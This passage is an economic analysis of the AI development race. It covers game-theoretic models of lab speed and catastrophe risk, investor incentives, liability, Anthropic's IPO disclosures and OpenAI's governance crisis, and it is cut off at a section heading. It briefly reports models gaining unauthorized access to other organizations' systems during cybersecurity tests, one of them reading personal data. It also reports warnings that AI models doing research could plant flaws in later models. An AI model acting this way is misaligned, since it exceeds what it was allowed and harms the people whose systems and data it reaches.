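A lab deciding alone loses more from a delay, and removes less danger by it, than it would under a common rule. If it arrives a month after its two rivals, its chance of the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3*B*, so the lab loses 0.05*B*. It had expected 2*B* (its own business plus a one-in-three chance of 3*B*), so the loss is 2.5%, and the month's wait raises it to 2.75%. The lab's own delay removes only a third of *V*, because the rest of the industry's danger comes from the other two labs. It therefore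 accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, or *V* is at least 8.25%.

For any number of labs *N*, a racing lab's condition is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + *NB*). Here π is one half, and the sum is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. A racing lab demands 33 times as much safety for a month of delay as the same labs would demand if they decided together.

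### What racing costs the labs

| How the labs set their pace | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab for itself, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A government seems unlikely to hold capability research near zero for years, so the bottom row is probably the most useful for policy. A single year of shared delay achieves about 40% of the full rule's reduction in risk.

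The labs lose a lot by racing, even by their own reckoning. If *B* is 1, Gan's formulas imply that each lab can expect a payoff of 1.59 if all three follow the common rule and 0.48, or 70% less, if all three race. These figures allow for discounting and the risk of losing everything. But a lab that races while the other two follow the rule can expect 2.24, and one that follows the rule while the others race can expect only 0.34. The payoffs are therefore ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

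These figures leave out effects on the public. The common rule maximizes only the labs' combined value. Harm to everyone else would be a reason to go even slower, while customers' gains from better AI could be a reason to go faster.

Spending more on safety does little to slow the race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs raise research to 75% of their compute, because each extra month of delay now adds less safety at any given speed. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

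### How much of the gap comes from the prize?

Racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule because each wants the prize and takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Gan tries to separate these two causes by removing one at a time.

The chance of catastrophe is 75% when labs race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance drops to 12%. That closes 63 of the 69 points, so the prize appears to explain 91% of the gap. But its share is smaller if the other change comes first, and each lab has to count all the danger its own research adds, perhaps because it must compensate its rivals for any harm. The chance then drops to 33% while the labs still compete for the prize. Making the prize independent of speed lowers it from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize's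 share is 65%.

The order matters so much because the causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason for speed, the biggest of which is the prize.

Some of the prize's importance also comes from how Gan set κ, choosing the value that makes racing labs spend 50% of their compute on research. Discounting and the uncounted danger together justify a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the prize had to account for the rest. The calculation shows that if labs really race this fast at this level of risk, something besides those two forces must be driving them, but it can't show that labs do race this fast.

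The results differ if takeoff is less dangerous. The 25% column below uses an estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance of AI takeover by 2100. The column's figure for the length of takeoff under a common rule comes from the formula for *T*(*x*).

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| *V* that a racing lab demands | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
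| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Share of the gap due to the prize, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap due to the prize, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no positive value of κ produces a 50% research share, because discounting and the uncounted danger alone push labs past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk used in the model. But someone who puts the full-speed risk below about 12% doesn't need a prize to explain why labs race.

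The length of the takeoff period matters less. When Gan doubles the racing time to 36 months, takeoff under the common rule takes 84 months and the risks barely change. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, the 50% share is no longer an equilibrium. If κ stays at 0.075, labs then put all the compute they can into research.

### Two, three or four labs

With two labs instead of three, each puts 11% of its compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each puts in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. When a lab is added, each lab takes a smaller share of the total danger into account and has one more rival to take the prize from.

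Gan assumes that each new lab has its own chips but that the industry's total danger at any given pace stays the same. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more labs join, but overall risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding firms makes the race riskier because the industry puts a smaller share of its resources into safety. Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

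Whether giving firms more resources makes AI safer depends on the same threshold. More money or computing power per firm always brings general AI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the result safer because they spend some of it on safety, but above the threshold it adds to the risk. A tax on computing power could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with few firms.

A year earlier, one of the three had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that two rivals are usually the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In its model, each player chooses how many restrictions to place on a technology. Fewer restrictions make a player more competitive, but if anyone goes past some unknown limit, everyone is destroyed. The paper opens with the example of Manhattan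 Project physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

When *N* players are level, being slightly more reckless raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage rarely decides a contest with many players. The added danger doesn't shrink this way as players join, because a player who is more reckless than all the others causes the whole increase. Under Polborn's formula, two players are the worst case as long as they value winning less than avoiding a catastrophe.

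The chance of winning depends on the number of labs in the same way in Gan's model as in Polborn's, but the two differ in how danger adds up. In Gan's model, each lab contributes part of the danger, so a new lab either reduces the other labs' share of responsibility or adds danger of its own. In Polborn's, the danger depends only on the most reckless player, so a careful newcomer adds none. Polborn's assumption fits a single threshold in nature, like the one the physicists feared. If losing control of an AI is more like an accident that could happen separately at each lab, Gan's assumption is closer, and risk rises with the number of labs.

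### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also considers a case where one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% and the other two remain free to choose their own pace. Those two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 61% even if its rivals had stayed at 50%, because one of three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. But the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. In Polborn's model, unilateral restraint would not reduce the danger, because the remaining players would still determine its level.

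Researchers disagree about whether rivals slow down when a lab holds back. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that rivals should slow down if the commitment is credible, and that every firm can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize Π is above *N*(*N* − 2)*B*, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three labs, the prize must be above 3*B*. It equals 3*B* in the main scenario, so rivals there don't react to a small cut by one lab. With four labs, the prize must be above 8*B*, and rivals speed up if it is below that.

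When one lab drops back, its rivals have a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes them more careful. But an extra month's lead is also worth more to a strong contender than to one of many, which makes them hurry. The disagreement probably depends on how much a losing lab still earns. If it earns nothing, *B* is zero and Gan's condition always holds, so rivals always slow down. The more a losing lab can earn, the less one lab's restraint can be expected to spread to its rivals.

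### If every lab published its findings

One of Gan's results is that if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, all the labs work from the same frontier and slow down to the pace they would keep under a common rule, without anyone forcing them to. This goes against the usual worry that open source makes AI development more reckless.

Under full sharing, no lab can get ahead, so research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning. Sharing also changes how a lab weighs danger against speed. When one of three labs does more research, it advances the shared frontier a third as far as if all three did. The lab therefore gets a third of the time saving for a third of the extra danger. The whole industry faces the same trade-off, so the lab makes the same choice the industry would make as a whole. Removing only the prize for winning would leave the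 labs spending 0.33% of their compute on research, compared with 0.06% under full sharing.

Here the labs share the capability itself, rather than just knowing how strong their rivals are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge could raise or lower the risk.

Real releases fall far short of this ideal. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, so labs still have some reason to race. Labs also keep some research private. Foreign competitors can read whatever labs publish, but Gan's model leaves them out. The model also treats the danger as AI systems escaping control, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published methods. And it doesn't explain why a lab would start publishing everything when it could get ahead by secretly holding something back. The result is useful mainly because it identifies what drives the race,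 which is private leads and dangers that labs don't take into account.

### When two firms might hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly never holds, because any lab that keeps it would do better by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two profit-seeking firms can sometimes hold back. The results differ mainly because Gan's labs choose a research share once and stick to it, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm therefore has to expect that if it races ahead, its rival will too.

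Each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, improves at a steady speed *g*, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once its capability is above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. Each firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

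In the simplest version, the danger is a constant hazard λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two thresholds then determine what the firms do:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they can't sustain a slower pace. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by this amount, which more than pays for the danger.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and holding back are equilibria. Both firms would rather hold back, but if one expects the other to race regardless, racing is still its best reply.
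- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm with a racing rival would gain by slowing down for a while.

Suppose safety improves half as fast as firms could develop AI, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20%, and a year of racing by its rival lowers them by 10%. The thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. If the hazard is 3%, the firms race. If it is 7%, they may or may not race, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. The firms in this example consider only their own profits, so a 3% annual chance of a disaster that kills millions of people would not stop them.

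In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is ahead gives up its lead by slowing down until its rival catches up, and the two then advance together only as fast as safety improves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a big lead allows a careful team to stay careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because the wait for safety to catch up would be long and dangerous anyway. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

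All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, but labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that breaks a tacit agreement can race for the whole lag, and it keeps its lead permanently even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

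So in the middle range, holding back works only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers from the example and a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about one year when the hazard is 5.5%, and about two years when it is 6%. If the hazard is below the lower threshold, no lag is short enough, and if it is above the upper one, the firms can hold back whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follow their internal progress.

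Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop, even if they can observe it well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing AI but can never restart, and assumes that the danger comes only from developing AI, not from using it. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately and knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

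They then suppose that a firm suspects its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even between two firms that would both have been willing to stop. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going and let the rival stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection becomes very fast.

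## What do investors gain from speed, and which losses do they not bear?

In most of the race models, labs are careful only because a catastrophe would end their own profits. Those profits belong to shareholders, and the law limits what shareholders can lose, a rule called limited liability. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its victims can take everything the company owns, but not the shareholders' homes or savings. Someone who buys $1,000 of stock in a lab can lose at most $1,000, however much damage the lab causes.

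Limited liability makes it easier to raise money for projects like railways and data centers, because few people would buy shares in a company run by strangers if the company's mistakes could bankrupt them. It becomes a problem when a company can do far more damage than it can pay for, because shareholders don't bear the rest of the loss.

Suppose a lab's investors must choose between two plans. The slow plan pays them 2 for certain. The fast plan is a gamble:

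| Result of the fast plan | Probability | Investors receive | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Commercial failure | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Disaster | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

The fast plan pays investors 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, on average, so they prefer it to the slow plan. It also gives outsiders an expected loss of 0.1 × 100, or 10. Counting everyone, the fast plan is worth −7.5 and the slow plan 2. The fast plan would be better overall only if outsiders lost less than 5 in a disaster, but investors' expected return is 2.5 however much outsiders lose.

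The investors lose as much money in a disaster as in an ordinary commercial failure, so they have no financial reason to pay for a safety measure that would turn a disaster into an ordinary failure. If such a measure worked every time, it would be worth 10 to outsiders and nothing to investors.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies spent less on pollution control. Chemical plants are very different from AI labs, and the effect was modest, but its direction is consistent with the example.

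### Venture funds, technology companies and public shareholders

The example treats investors as one person who cares only about the average outcome, and a venture fund comes close to that. It buys stakes in dozens of young companies, expects most of them to disappoint, and earns nearly all its return from a few that grow enormously. If ten of its companies face the choice above, the fund gets 20 if they all go slowly and about 25 if they all go fast. A founder with a whole fortune in one company might prefer the certain 2, but the fund can absorb the loss of any one company because it owns stakes in many. The fund also wants growth soon because it has to return money to its own backers, usually after about ten years.

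Big technology companies have more complicated interests, because the same company can be a lab's investor, supplier and rival. Google owns stock in Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through the Gemini models. Anthropic's commitment to buy from Google's cloud business stood at about $121.3 billion in early November 2026, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). As a shareholder, Google gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable. As a supplier, it gains when Anthropic uses more computing power, even if Anthropic never makes a profit. Google's only commercial reason to want Anthropic to slow down is that Gemini could then get ahead.

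Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, is also its largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, which it could do only by raising money from investors. If OpenAI slowed down, Microsoft would lose sales as well as some of the value of its stake.

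Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, and the price they will pay for a lab's shares depends mostly on how much they expect the lab to grow. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth was 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter.

Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 47% growth in three months "not good growth" for the company, though it would be extraordinary for most others. He attributed the weak quarter partly to users disliking several Claude models while OpenAI had an impressive new one. Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was that small because traders already knew Claude had fallen behind.

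A lab's share price depends partly on how its latest model compares with its rivals'. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both under pressure to keep releasing better models to justify the valuations at which they planned to list. Public shareholders at Anthropic can't outvote the founders, but a falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and lowers the value of its employees' stock.

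### Money already promised

Goldman Sachs projects that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years (Mills). Labs have to commit much of this money before they know what they will earn. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo).

The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Equal installments over the roughly two decades that the contracts cover would come to about $45 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's current annualized revenue of about $68 billion. But the payments may not be equal, and that revenue also has to cover the company's other expenses.

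Fixed payments can push investors toward speed. Suppose the lab in the earlier example has promised to pay its suppliers 2 whatever happens. The slow plan then leaves investors nothing, while the fast plan leaves them 3 if it succeeds, which is worth 1.5 on average. The promise raises the fast plan's advantage for investors from 0.5 to 1.5.

A lab's promise to pay suppliers can make investors want a gamble they would otherwise turn down. If the fast plan succeeds only 30% of the time and the lab owes nothing, the plan is worth 1.5 to investors, so they prefer the slow plan, which is worth 2. Once the lab owes suppliers 2, the fast plan is worth 0.9 to investors and the slow plan is worth nothing, so they prefer the fast plan. If the gamble fails, the suppliers bear the loss because they don't get paid.

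This applies only to future payments. Money a lab has already spent is gone whichever plan it chooses, so it gives investors no good reason to hurry, although people often act as if it did.

Anthropic is far from the position in this example, since it had $131 billion on hand in October and could still sell stock. But it has warned investors how such a squeeze might begin. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) explains that some of the company's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their usage quickly. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could also default on other agreements, have to repay debt sooner and lose access to computing power. A lab that stopped releasing models for a year while its rivals continued could therefore lose customers immediately and still owe its suppliers the same amount.

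The third-quarter accounts also give some idea of what Anthropic will pay to get computing power sooner. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments", which costs significantly more than computing power on multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

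Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating how much computing power it would need, and it paid extra rather than wait. Much of that computing power may have gone to customers rather than research, so the $5 billion doesn't measure how much the company would pay to train models faster.

The stock offering brought in more money to spend. Two days before the shares began trading, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold 980 million at $83 and raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

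Under the earlier terms, about 97% of the shares came from the company itself, so the offering mostly paid for expansion and did little to let early investors cash out. Ortutay and Condon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, reported that Anthropic might spend some of the money on acquisitions and on infrastructure to compete with its rivals. They also noted that Amodei had called for slower development only weeks before Anthropic filed. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was expected to list its shares later.

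A lab that buys computing power doesn't have to use it to train stronger models. The lab can use the same chips to serve customers or study safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the top companies should keep their computing power away from model improvement, which would force a slowdown. Anthropic could do this and still honor all its contracts, as long as enough customers kept paying for models that were no longer improving. Their willingness to keep paying would depend largely on what Anthropic's rivals released in the meantime.

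### What Anthropic tells its investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it has to publish a list of things that could go wrong. Anthropic's list is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for the list in Meta's filing when it went public.

Anthropic tells investors in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't take enough care (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

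Anthropic also tells investors that commercial goals and competitive pressure play a part in its safety decisions, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). The company says its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

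On the cover of the filing, Anthropic explains that the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and its public purpose. Buyers therefore had notice that the company might or might not give up some profit for safety.

The conflict is sharpest over the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. But Anthropic also lists this automation among the dangers. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warns that if those models misbehave, they could introduce flaws into its systems or into the training of later models (Nolan).

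Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In an amendment on November 2, the company told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Eight days later, another amendment said the company had reached it, a judgment based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. An investor reading the amendments would learn that the business depended on a development the company considered dangerous enough to need special rules, and that this development was arriving on schedule.

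Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the risk section of its IPO filing, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that Anthropic counts only what the harms could cost its shareholders. The section even lists Anthropic's frankness as a risk, because its public statements "may be used against us in litigation."

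Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to publish a second document, alongside its prospectus, about costs to everyone other than investors. Chakravorti is right that the prospectus is not enough. A prospectus exists to protect people buying shares, so it covers harm to a hospital patient only if the patient might sue or a customer might leave. Chakravorti compiled a register of 103 AI harms with Oxfam and cites it in support of the proposal, though several of the examples have little to do with Anthropic. A Dutch fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged people years before Claude existed, and the Kenyan workers who labeled disturbing text did so for OpenAI.

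Companies also write these lists to protect themselves, because shareholders can't easily sue over a risk the company disclosed. The list is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks each risk is. It is better evidence of what buyers knew when they paid $5 a share more than the top of the range proposed two days before trading began.

### Would someone who owns every lab want a slower race?

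Many shareholders invest through pension funds and index funds, which buy a small piece of nearly every listed company. This gives them stakes in several competing labs and in the banks, hospitals and factories that an AI disaster could damage, so in theory they should dislike the race between labs.

Suppose that when the fast plan in the example succeeds, 3 of the 5 it gains comes from taking other labs' customers. An investor who owns the same share of every lab gains only 2 from this success, or 1 on average, and so prefers the slow plan even without counting the disaster. If 10 of the 100 in damage falls on other companies in the portfolio, the fast plan is worth nothing to this investor. The other 90 still falls on people whose losses don't affect any share price.

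In Gan's model, someone with equal stakes in all three labs would get the same share of the prize whichever lab won, and so would prefer the 69 months under the common rule to the 18 months of a race.

Economists have looked for this kind of influence in other industries. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) studied US airlines that shared many large shareholders, and estimated that tickets on the average route cost 3% to 7% more than they would have with separate owners. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reexamined the data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* and concluded that the airlines' market shares explained the pattern, rather than their ownership. Economists therefore still disagree about whether common owners reduce competition at all. Less competition between airlines would have hurt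 customers, so a regulator might reasonably be suspicious of fund managers who asked AI labs to compete less.

There is little sign of such restraint in AI so far. This is weak evidence against the theory, because diversified shareholders have only recently been able to buy shares in the independent labs. SpaceX, which has an AI business, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic listed in November. But index funds have owned shares in Google and Microsoft for much longer, and this has not obviously slowed either company.

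I expect the restraint to stay weak even after more labs go public. A fund that persuaded the labs to slow down would pay the whole cost of the campaign but get only a small part of the benefit, with the rest going to competing funds. At Anthropic, it would also have to persuade founders it can't outvote. Google has something closer to common ownership, since it runs one lab and owns part of Anthropic, but that stake carries almost no votes.

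Diversified investors also have reasons to want speed. They own the companies that make the chips, build the data centers and supply the power, so much of the $7 trillion in planned spending would become revenue for businesses in their portfolios. They also gain if AI makes their other companies more profitable. A slower race would protect them from a disaster but delay these gains, so an investor who thinks a disaster unlikely could sensibly prefer a faster one.

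The worst catastrophe may have the least effect on share prices. If AI killed everyone, an Anthropic share would be worthless, but so would government bonds and gold. Selling AI stocks gives no protection against extinction, so the possibility of it doesn't make them a worse investment than anything else. An investor could agree with Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate of the risk and still pay full price. Share prices should react more to limited disasters that hurt one company, because its shareholders would survive and bear the loss.

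Professional investment advice seems to judge AI risks by what the company could lose. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats AI that goes rogue mainly as an operational risk, which could hurt the company through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, lost trust and slower deployment. Rolfes counts slower deployment as a loss, though people worried about safety might welcome it.

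Shared investors have also weakened one of the outside checks on labs. Mills reports that some people distrust independent safety evaluators partly because the evaluators draw on the same pool of investors and funders as AI companies.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a lab pay for the damage it does, so that its owners bear some of the loss they would otherwise escape. According to Mills, some opponents of a slowdown, including President Trump, say the threat of civil or criminal liability gives companies a reason to make their products safe.

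The threat of liability works up to the value of what the company could lose. Suppose the lab in the example has other assets worth *A*, and a court would take all of them after a disaster. The fast plan is then worth 2.5 − 0.1*A* to the owners, so they prefer the slow plan when *A* is above 5, even if the company couldn't pay the full 100. But if victims have only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the owners prefer the slow plan only when *A* is above 20.

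By this reasoning, a valuable lab should be more careful than a start-up with nothing to lose. The stock market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, which victims could never collect but the owners would lose if a disaster ended the business. Heavy commitments weaken this incentive to be careful because they reduce what the owners would have left even without a disaster.

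Liability works well for the kind of accident labs have already had. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one had read an individual's personal information. The company could easily pay for damage on that scale. When the damage exceeds what the company is worth, outsiders again bear the rest, and in the extreme case nobody would be left to sue.

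Insurance could in principle make owners pay for risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the lab and charge it more for dangerous plans. In the example, full cover against the damage to outsiders would cost at least 10, far more than the fast plan could earn, so the investors would choose the slow plan. But Anthropic warns that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan).

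The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to carry private insurance and has capped what they can owe after an accident. They must now also pay into a shared fund if any reactor has a serious accident, so each operator has a financial interest in the safety of the others. Operators owe nothing beyond the cap, and Congress decides who pays for the rest.

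## Can a lab's legal structure protect safety from investors and staff?

Courts and insurers put pressure on a lab from outside, but its founders can also write its legal documents to give people who want profit less say from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this, in different ways, and both have since changed their arrangements. They were trying to prevent amoral drift, the tendency of a company with a social mission to give it up for profit under market pressure.

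### Why shareholders who care may still sell

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies their theory to AI labs. Hart and Zingales assume that many shareholders dislike profiting from harm, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for it, and hardly anyone feels responsible in a company with millions of shares.

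Suppose someone owns 100 shares in a careful company, worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to raise profits in a way that will do $50 million of damage to other people. The shareholder is fairly unselfish and would pay 50 cents to spare others a dollar of damage. They would block the bid if they could do it alone, because preventing the damage is worth $25 million to them and selling brings in only $1,000 extra. But the chance that 100 shares decide the outcome might be one in 100,000. Refusing to sell would then prevent $500 of damage on average. That is worth $250 to the shareholder, less than the $1,000 they would give up, so they sell.

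The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder takes over a company whose owners all wanted it to stay careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A vote on the bidder's plan would turn out differently, because all the shareholders would get the extra money if the plan passed, however they had voted. Shareholders who voted no would lose that money only if their own vote was decisive, and in that case it would also prevent all the damage.

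Drift can happen even if no one bids for the company. Directors who want to keep their jobs can raise profits in the harmful way themselves, so that a bidder would have nothing to gain. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could write the mission into the company's charter, keep shares with extra votes, or hand control to a board like a charity's. Each takes power from ordinary shareholders. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all three.

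These defenses do seem to work against takeovers, although the trouble at OpenAI came from people who didn't need to buy the company. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a rival lab, offered $97.4 billion for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately turned the offer down, and Musk had no large group of small shareholders to appeal to. Anthropic has had many small shareholders since its public offering in November 2026, but someone who bought every share on the market would still have only 49.9% of the votes.

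### OpenAI before the crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, normally only the directors or the state's attorney general, not donors, can sue to enforce those duties.

Donations did not cover the cost of competitive AI research, so in 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit set up a for-profit arm under its own control. The new arm sold equity to investors and gave it to employees. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The cap was loose, since Microsoft's $13 billion could have grown to $1.3 trillion before reaching it.

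OpenAI also promised that licenses for artificial general intelligence would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not investors. The nonprofit's directors had final authority over all of this. They chose their own successors, no investor could remove them, and they could dismiss the chief executive whenever they thought the mission required it.

### The November 2023 crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave almost no detail. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) concludes that concern about safety was apparently at least part of the reason.

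Altman's dismissal alarmed Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI could not replace either. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that the work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers. Microsoft's share price fell on the news, and the company promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one.

The other group was the employees, many of whom owned OpenAI stock but had had few chances to sell it. A sale to outside investors was in preparation, but after the dismissal investors began to back out, and some considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

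About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, an OpenAI supplier that had just offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The directors could legally have refused, but if the staff had left, they would have kept control of a company with only about 70 employees.

The directors gave way within days, after negotiations in which Microsoft played a central part. Altman returned as chief executive and later rejoined the board, and all but one of the original directors left. Their successors came mostly from government and the technology industry.

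The employees' share sale went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Stock worth $1 million at the old price was now worth about $2.8 million, and it might have been worth nothing if the directors had held out.

### Employees and suppliers who own part of the lab

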